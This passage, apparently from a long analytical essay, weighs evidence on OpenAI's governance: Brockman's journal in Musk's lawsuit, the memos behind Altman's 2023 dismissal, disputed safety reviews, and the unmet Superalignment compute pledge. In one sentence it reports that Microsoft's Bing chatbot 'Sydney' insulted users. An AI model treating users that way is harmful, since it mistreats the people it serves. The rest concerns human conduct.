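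Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, gave Musk a similar assurance that month, telling him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The assurance looks suspicious because Brockman had favoured a for-profit in July and would favour one again in November. But if Zilis was writing after Musk's ultimatum, Brockman may only have been choosing between the two options Musk had left him.

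OpenAI says that in October, Zilis relayed a firmer demand from Musk. He wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the non-profit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. They considered this but never accepted. On 6 November, while they were still deciding, Brockman wrote in his journal that he couldn't say they were committed, because it would be a lie if they became a b-corp three months later.

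Within those three months the founders backed a plan that involved a for-profit subsidiary, and Musk knew about it. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 he agreed to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of new digital tokens. By the end of the month he had withdrawn his support. In an email replying to him on 31 January, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said that to keep it they must try their best to "remain a non-profit".

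In that email, Brockman also told Musk that investors had a "very large appetite" for OpenAI and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure. Someone as experienced as Musk could see where that might lead, which weakens the accusation, which a comparison with the November journal entry might prompt, that Brockman said one thing and wanted another. Brockman was also writing to a donor he hoped to keep, and he presented non-profit status partly as a way to win trust, so the email is only modest evidence of how much he valued that status for its own sake.

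Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that capped its investors' returns and answered to the non-profit. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and says his only comment was a request to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new arm.

### How the journal reached the court

Musk sued in 2024, and his lawyers obtained the journal when the two sides exchanged documents. In March 2026 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give parts of the journal to newspapers and authors suing over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

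Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in California, had first considered the founders' emails when he asked her to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit before trial. She called some of the emails "highly suggestive" but refused the request, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk had to show that he would probably win his case, and she thought it was a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for a stated purpose.

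In January 2026 the judge let a jury hear Musk's case against OpenAI, which had asked her to reject his claims without a trial. American judges may do that only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, here Musk, and they must read disputed evidence in his favour. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. That was enough to send the case to a jury, but she did not find that he intended to deceive anyone. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) lists the surviving claims against OpenAI as fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust.

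Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Law that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", which goes further than the judge did. The judge's summary of the journal was also harsher than the journal itself. She wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie", but left out his condition, "if three months later we're doing b-corp".

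The dates are also a problem for Musk. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* puts his donations at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Assurances he received in autumn 2017 came too late to influence those donations. OpenAI puts his total at under $45 million, so the assurances could have influenced at most about $7 million. The judge held that the timing affected how much Musk could claim and whether he had sued in time, but was not a reason to dismiss the claim.

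### The fragments and the passages around them

OpenAI answered the day after the ruling by printing longer passages with Musk's chosen fragments highlighted. The comparison doesn't always help OpenAI.

| Fragment in Musk's filing | What surrounds it in OpenAI's version | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a B-corp or an ordinary company of that kind | Weakens Musk's case: he was planning the change himself |
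| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Brockman adds that they also want to get back to work and don't clearly see how to get there | Makes the plan less definite, but leaves the preference intact |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | He goes on to draft what they should say: "right now we have these concerns" | Helps OpenAI: he was looking for a statement that would be true |
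| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | The sentence ends "just without him", and Brockman has just predicted "a very nasty fight" | Hurts OpenAI: the for-profit they wanted had no place for Musk |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman calls this a "realization" after a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone well | Helps OpenAI: he was deciding against the idea |

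OpenAI mainly argued that nobody had deceived Musk about wanting a for-profit, because he wanted one too. The emails support this. Musk had Brockman's plan in writing in July and registered a company in September. According to notes of a September call, he said that the non-profit "should still exist in some form", which is roughly the structure OpenAI has now. OpenAI also argued that Brockman and Sutskever turned down Musk's October terms because it would have been deceptive to accept them and then create a for-profit without his approval. Accepting might have restored his funding, so if that was their reason, they gave up possible funding to avoid making a false promise. But they had other reasons to refuse, since Musk's terms would also have given him more power over the board.

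The wish to be rid of Musk is harder for OpenAI to explain. The longer passage includes the line "the true answer is that we want him out", which was not in Musk's fragments. OpenAI concedes that the founders "privately considered" removing him from the board. It says they decided against it on moral grounds, and quotes a journal line about Sutskever feeling that they should keep Musk and try to make the non-profit work. Brockman's remark about not being honest may well have been accurate, because Musk knew that they liked the idea of a for-profit but may not have known that they still wanted one without him.

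That would be a serious matter between business partners, but it has less bearing on the safety promise. The founders said they resisted Musk because no single person should control AGI, and the journal supports that explanation. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes entries in which Brockman wondered whether they wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". He was writing privately, not trying to impress a donor or a judge. He also weighed Musk's fame and resources in the same entries, so concern about Musk controlling AGI was one of several considerations.

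OpenAI also chose which passages to quote. Its version of the 6 November notes has an ellipsis between the remark about honesty and the meeting with Musk. An outsider can see that Musk's side trimmed the quotations, but can't tell whether the missing lines would help OpenAI or embarrass it further.

### Brockman's testimony and the verdict

Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, first questioned him about money, and Brockman agreed that he had paid nothing for a stake now worth close to $30 billion. Molo then showed the jury a journal entry from August 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman said that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

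The size of Brockman's fortune in 2026 is weak evidence of what he intended in 2017, when OpenAI was a small laboratory that might have failed. The August entry is better evidence, because it shows that he was thinking about his own wealth while he helped to choose the structure. Musk could have guessed this at the time, because Brockman and Sutskever admitted to him in September 2017 that financial return was influencing them, but they made no such admission to the public.

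*Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reported that Brockman also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit. OpenAI's lawyers likewise said that nobody had promised it would stay one forever. The judge's January ruling, however, had described both Altman and Brockman as committing to the structure in conversations with Zilis. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a commitment. "Enthusiastic" and "would like to continue" describe a present attitude, which a person can hold honestly and soon drop. But Musk had just demanded a firm commitment before he would give any more money, so he could reasonably have taken these statements as a partial answer.

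Brockman said the "steal the non-profit" line referred to voting Musk off the board. He told the court that doing so would have served the mission, "but it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reports that he also testified that he, Sutskever and Altman had considered such a vote, and that he and Sutskever decided it felt "wrong".

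This account fits the rest of the entry, in which Brockman writes that they want Musk out, but it fits the line less well, because the next words are "to convert to a b-corp without him". Brockman probably had both steps in mind, removing Musk and then converting. Musk's later departure changes the moral question somewhat. He left by his own choice, and OpenAI says he told staff at a farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year. Converting after that is different from forcing him out in order to convert, though it did produce the for-profit without Musk that Brockman had worried about.

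On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They served only as advisers, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue, and according to Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*, the jury found that he had known as far back as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

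The verdict form covered only the time limit for suing, so the jurors never had to decide whether Brockman or Altman had deceived anyone. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the founders were honest or that Musk misread the journal. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The judge suggested that he would struggle, because when he learned of the conduct is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. An appeal probably won't settle whether the founders were sincere either. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the court will consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable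 person in Musk's position should have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

### How much the journal proves

Brockman's journal had no reader to influence, so if he wrote that he wanted a b-corp, he almost certainly wanted one that day.

It is harder to tell how long he kept wanting it. In the same notes, he wrote "we prefer the non-profit to tesla" and ranked three options: a b-corp with a suitable control structure, then a non-profit with a lot of funding, then quitting to do their own thing. The ranking suggests he hadn't settled on a plan. Musk's lawyers could also choose among entries from 2017 and 2018, and his preferences could have changed over that time.

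The famous line about a lie probably makes it slightly less likely that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. Someone who had decided to mislead him would have had little reason to write that he *couldn't* say they were committed, whereas an undecided person with a conscience might well have written it. The remark about Musk's story being correct makes deceit more likely, and by a larger amount, because "still wanting" describes a wish that Brockman already had and expected Musk to learn of too late.

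Brockman was also only one of the founders and could not change OpenAI's structure alone. His notes are second-hand evidence about the others, and they suggest that nobody held a firm position. Altman described his own views as weak and offered to "figure out the b-corp" if the other two would be unhappy without it. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but said he could be happy in a non-profit. Brockman was an interested party, but he had no obvious reason to make his colleagues sound more flexible than they were.

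The journal is much better evidence of how committed the founders were to the nonprofit than of whether they deceived anyone. By November 2017, at least two founders were willing to keep OpenAI a nonprofit only if donors gave enough money, so they were no longer sincerely committed to it. Emails from that July show the same thinking. Nothing in the published entries suggests that the founders' 2015 promise was false when they made it. They seem to have changed their minds once they understood how much computing power would cost.

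The lawsuit focused on what Musk knew, which was far more than most people outside OpenAI did. OpenAI was still a non-profit until March 2019, so it was not lying when it called itself one. But by then its leaders had been privately discussing a for-profit for about twenty months, and a donor or new employee who chose OpenAI because it was a non-profit would have wanted to know that. Musk recognized the problem on the September 2017 call, when he said that in making the change they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

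The founders did keep part of the safeguard, since the non-profit still controls the company. In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman defended the 2019 structure partly by saying that it let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. That power would matter only if the board were willing to use it against people like Brockman, who now had billions of dollars at stake.

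## The memos behind Sam Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their oversight. They gave no example of anything he had misstated or left out. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman lost his position as board chairman.

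The directors told their own executives little more. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, made plans to hire him and any staff who followed. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Within days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

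The staff letter is weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Few if any of the people who signed it knew what the directors knew, and many owned shares that OpenAI's collapse would have made worthless. They may also have heard Altman's side first. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that she and her colleagues had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Local News Matters.

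The directors had a 52-page memo but did not make it public. Outsiders could reasonably suspect that they had nothing specific to show, since people with good evidence usually produce it when their jobs depend on it.

### Sutskever's memo and where it came from

Sutskever, who also sat on the board, wrote the memo for the three independent directors: McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Musk's lawyers questioned him about it under oath on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* gives the fullest public account of how he put it together. The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions]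 disappear".

Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, according to the deposition, and a judge later ordered him to hand it over. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* described Brockman as its author. Reporting on the main memo also differs from the deposition. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) said he gathered evidence for about a year. According to the deposition, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them.

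In either version, he had reached his conclusion before he wrote the memo. He believed the right action was "termination", and he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The memo is therefore a case for dismissing Altman, and its weight as evidence depends on the individual items, not its length.

Sutskever testified that he got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him whether he had checked several of the claims. One was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He had not asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his only source for a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. When Eddy asked why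 he hadn't checked that with Brockman, he answered that it "didn't occur to me".

The memo suggested colleagues whom the directors might want to question, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had questioned them. He told Eddy that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". Some of the memo's claims were first-hand, such as his accusation that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That could be lying, or the behaviour of a manager who hates to disappoint anyone.

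Sutskever and Murati therefore don't count as two independent witnesses, because much of their evidence was the same. Murati's own sworn account became public in May 2026. In recorded testimony, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and agreed that he had at times deceived her. But she had wanted him to stay, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

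So one of the executives demanding an explanation had supplied much of the material for it. The directors gave no detailed examples, perhaps partly because any such example might have identified her.

### Toner's account and the law firm's review

In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had overseen the review. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. It also found that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the evidence behind these findings.

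That May, Toner gave a podcast interview that was the first detailed account from the directors who had dismissed Altman. She accused him of withholding information for years and of sometimes lying to the board. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Hagey puts the fund at $175 million and reports Altman's reply that he did not benefit from it. Toner also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

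The review and Toner's account can both be right about safety, although they appear to contradict each other. A board can dismiss a chief executive for misreporting a safety review without believing that the model was dangerous. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid to testify about non-profit boards, argued at the trial that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. A board that meets a few times a year learns about most safety reviews from the chief executive, so it can't oversee safety if his reports are unreliable. McCauley similarly testified that the directors doubted their oversight was meaningful at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

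Outsiders can't easily judge whether the review was impartial. Taylor and Summers joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them an interest in a calm outcome. Sutskever, who had as much cause as anyone to distrust the result, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The investigators had interviewed him, but he felt too removed from the process to assess it.

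### What the board heard about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. Three of the accusations against Altman concern what he said or failed to say about this committee's work.

According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This is probably the most useful of the safety claims, because the committee's records should show which enhancements it approved. They would not show whether Altman knew he was wrong. A chief executive can easily confuse "approved" with "about to be approved", though a careful one would check before telling the board.

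The second accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal. Sutskever's memo had a section on Altman "lying to Mira" about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought the model needed a committee review. In the deposition, Sutskever admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon, so the claim was hearsay as long as his memo was the main source for it. He also didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that.

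Murati's testimony strengthened the evidence considerably. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the committee. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). She could speak directly to what Altman said to her. Her evidence that it was false is less direct, because it depends on what the lawyers had advised, and Kwon is the better witness on that.

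Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and he asked Schizer to assume this when giving his opinion. Neither Sutskever's deposition nor Murati's answer establishes that. Altman may have misdescribed the legal advice, but the safeguard would still have worked if Murati then made sure that the review took place.

The third accusation is about a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in India, in its Bing search engine, without the committee's approval. Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

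Microsoft's explanation of its early chatbot tests changed. In February 2023 its new Bing chatbot alarmed people by insulting users and calling itself Sydney, and Mollman reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023) that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That may well have been true, since a test can begin with one model and continue with another, but most readers would have concluded that GPT-4 wasn't involved. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, later told the New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4, but Microsoft then confirmed that they had. Shaw may not have known which model the tests used, but anyone who relied on his denial would have dismissed an accurate accusation.

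The India release reflects worse on Microsoft than on OpenAI, which had reportedly advised against the test. How badly it reflects on Altman depends on when he found out. Madhyamam describes the test as hidden from OpenAI's leadership at the time, in which case he couldn't have reported it then. But if he knew by the time of the board meeting, he didn't tell the board about a breach of the main safety process OpenAI shared with its largest partner.

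Shivon Zilis, a board member when ChatGPT came out, supported Toner on a related complaint, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without "any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral, but Toner had made the same complaint two years earlier. The lack of notice is weaker evidence of concealment than it sounds, because a chief executive might not think to tell his board about a launch he expected to be minor.

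Altman's alleged errors and omissions would all have reduced the obstacles to a release. This pattern is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems. Honest mistakes should sometimes have the opposite effect, such as telling the board that a review was unfinished when the committee had already approved the product. But people collecting evidence of dishonesty would not have saved a screenshot of a mistake like that.

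### The quarrel over Toner's paper

A few weeks before the dismissal, CSET published Toner's paper, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The New York Times reported at the time that Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues that a director's criticism carried a lot of weight and that federal regulators were already investigating OpenAI.

Altman's complaint had some basis. Directors normally raise objections inside the boardroom, and Toner had praised a direct competitor in print. Even Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone, called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" in his deposition. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving.

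Unlike the directors of a normal company, OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to a mission of benefiting humanity, and OpenAI had told the public that most of them were independent. If a director can criticise the company in public and keep her seat, that is evidence that the board is independent. Altman put that evidence at risk when he tried to remove Toner to protect the company's reputation. CSET's paper had warned that when an organisation sends several signals at once, they may contradict each other.

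Toner's seat also affected the balance of votes on the board, which had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the three independent directors. Sutskever and the independents could outvote Altman and Brockman four to two. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the vote would have been tied three to three. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board, which would be more serious than disliking her paper. At the trial, Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

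OpenAI's lawyers used the deposition to suggest that Toner had a bias of her own. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors heard a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, with Anthropic's leaders in charge. He was very unhappy about it, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner's support for the merger makes her a less detached witness, but it doesn't show that she dismissed Altman to help a rival. She may well have supported it because she believed what she had written about the two companies.

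### Altman's reply and what the testimony is worth

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo first asked whether Altman was completely trustworthy, then raised the accusations from former directors and executives. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and attributed the conflict with the board to "misunderstandings". He also described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal".

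Misunderstanding could plausibly explain any one of these episodes, but it becomes a less plausible explanation as more of Altman's close colleagues report the same experience. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events". These witnesses had talked to each other and shared documents in 2023, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Dario Amodei may be a more independent source, although he now runs OpenAI's closest competitor. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the magazine's reporters drew on memos that Amodei, Sutskever and other staff had compiled, and described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei left OpenAI in 2020,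 so he had no direct knowledge of the GPT-4 reviews, but he knew what Altman was like to work for without relying on Murati's account.

Most of the witnesses have such an interest. Murati and Sutskever have both founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever also estimated in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong financial reason to protect Altman's reputation, and he still confirmed the accusation. He had changed sides in 2023 because he didn't want OpenAI destroyed, and he never testified that he had come to think Altman was honest.

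### What people could know, and when

In November 2023 outsiders could tell that four directors believed Altman had misled them, and believed it strongly enough to risk the company, but could hardly judge whether they were right. The most important fact about OpenAI's safety promise, however, was already public. The company had said that a non-profit board governed it, but that board could not uphold its most important decision once the staff and the main investor objected.

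The board was partly to blame for the failure. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the directors inexperienced, and a board that had prepared its case might have held out. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, contrary to its mission, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. A promise to put humanity ahead of the company does require someone to be willing to let the company fail, but Toner's reply was a poor way to win over people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

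By the middle of 2024, outsiders had Toner's specific accusations and a law firm's summary that seemed to play them down, but no documents from either side. They could fairly believe that Altman had been careless with the truth and remain unsure whether this extended to safety. The press added detail over the following year. Fortune (2025) repeated reporter Karen Hao's finding that Murati had told staff in 2023 that she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and that Sutskever had expressed a similar doubt.

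After the trial, there is good evidence that Altman told people around him things that weren't true, and fairly good evidence that at least one of those statements was about a safety review. There is little evidence that he knowingly released a dangerous model. The jury decided Musk's case on the statute of limitations, so no court has ruled on any of this. The accusations also don't show that OpenAI's safety reviews were a sham from the start. The committee apparently withheld approval from two of the three GPT-4 enhancements, and OpenAI objected to the India test, which suggests that some people there took the reviews seriously.

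The delay of two and a half years made the events harder to reconstruct. By 2025 Sutskever could no longer say for certain which director had asked him for the memo, or when. The delay also meant that investors and employees committed themselves without seeing what the old board had seen, while OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round and changed its corporate structure. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

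Publishing the memo in 2023 might not have kept Altman from returning. Murati and Sutskever knew its contents better than anyone, yet both signed the letter asking for him back.

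## OpenAI's computing pledge and its exit agreements

On 5 July 2023, four months before its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI pledged 20% of its "compute", or computing power, to the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), along with a research team that would try to solve the problem within four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's existing work on making AI follow human intentions, wrote the announcement and would lead the team.

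### What the 20% could mean

The announcement worded the pledge in two ways. Its opening lines said that OpenAI was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Further down, it said the 20% was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and added "over the next four years". It called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

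"To date" limits the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but people soon dropped those words. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike himself as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post referred to the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. "Secured" is also vague, since it might or might not cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

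OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the 20% over the four years, according to one source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The source said it could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The announcement also did not provide for progress reports or an outside audit.

These choices make an enormous difference because OpenAI grew so fast. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, disclosed its computing capacity, measured by the electricity the chips draw. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) gives 200 megawatts (MW) for 2023 and about 1,900 for 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* adds 600 for 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the 2023 and 2024 figures as year-end totals. If 200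 MW stands in for what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the pledge comes to:

| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 40 MW | 120 MW | 380 MW |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount in each of the four years | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| 5% of the 2023 amount in each year | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% in the fourth | 2 MW | 2 MW | 2 MW |

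The top row is how a casual reader would probably understand the pledge, but it conflicts with the words "to date". The other three rows fit the text, and until the fourth year begins, the most generous of them amounts to twenty times the least generous. Even 40 MW was only about 2% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. The share is smaller when measured in computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of those two years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been little more than 1% of the total by the end.

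The cost to OpenAI varied just as much. Its revenue in 2023 was about $2 billion, or $10 million for each megawatt. At that crude average, giving up 40 MW would have meant forgoing $400 million a year, and giving up 2 MW, $20 million. Friar said OpenAI could have grown faster with more computing power, so researchers and paying customers were competing for the same chips. The generous reading of the pledge would therefore have tested even a sincere commitment, but OpenAI could have met the least generous one with almost no effect on its business.

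### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. She had given Sutskever much of his evidence against Altman, so the refusals can't be blamed on Altman's carelessness alone.

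In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the six sources said the trouble got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and without him the team had nobody influential enough to win arguments over chips. The sixth source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have meant the pledge in July and let it lapse after Sutskever lost influence. The sixth account is more damaging, because it suggests that the people who controlled the chips never planned to provide them. Both accounts could be true, since an early shortage could have worsened.

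Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within a few days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI were gone by August.

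Closing the team did not necessarily break the pledge. OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes was open to the change in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may well have more influence on the people building the models if they work beside them. But they are also harder to count, so outsiders lost the only group whose share of the chips they could have asked about.

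Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by thanking him for his work and saying that OpenAI had to keep increasing its safety efforts as its models became more consequential. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling future ones. That view is defensible, but it differed from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier, and the reply did not address the complaint about chips. OpenAI also did not respond to Kahn's questions.

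In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. In their letter (US Senate, 2024), they described it as 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" and left out the words "to date". OpenAI answered that it was upholding the commitment over multiple years, and Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. OpenAI said in its letter that it had always meant this.

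The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute. But those teams were to help control superintelligent AI, and OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts the chips it uses to make ChatGPT safer, it has replaced its original promise with one that is much easier to keep.

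The four years end in July 2027, so on the least generous reading of the pledge, OpenAI could refuse nearly every request for three years and still keep its word. That makes a breach hard to prove, but the refusals are evidence about intent. People who mean to give away a fifth of a scarce resource usually decide who gets it and when, but if Kahn's source is right, OpenAI never gave the team even a clear way to calculate its share. Ayres and Klass distinguish *not intending to perform* from *intending not to perform*. The evidence fits the first, a promise made without a plan, better than the second, a plot to deceive. Sutskever and Leike, who wrote the pledge, also had good reason to want the chips but did not control the budget.

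Kahn's anonymous sources were close to a team that had lost an argument, so they may have had a grievance. But they were reporting a quantity that OpenAI could look up. If the team had received its share, OpenAI could have refuted the story by publishing the figure.

### How the exit agreements worked

Kahn's sources said they would not give their names because they feared losing their jobs or their *vested equity*, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned by working there. OpenAI had made keeping that stake depend on what people signed when they left.

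Employees held their equity as units in holding companies named Aestas. Under the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a departing employee had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims", or the company would cancel all of that person's units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but the agreement required this one to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could add other terms. An employee who read the "general release" clause closely would probably have expected only the promise not to sue.

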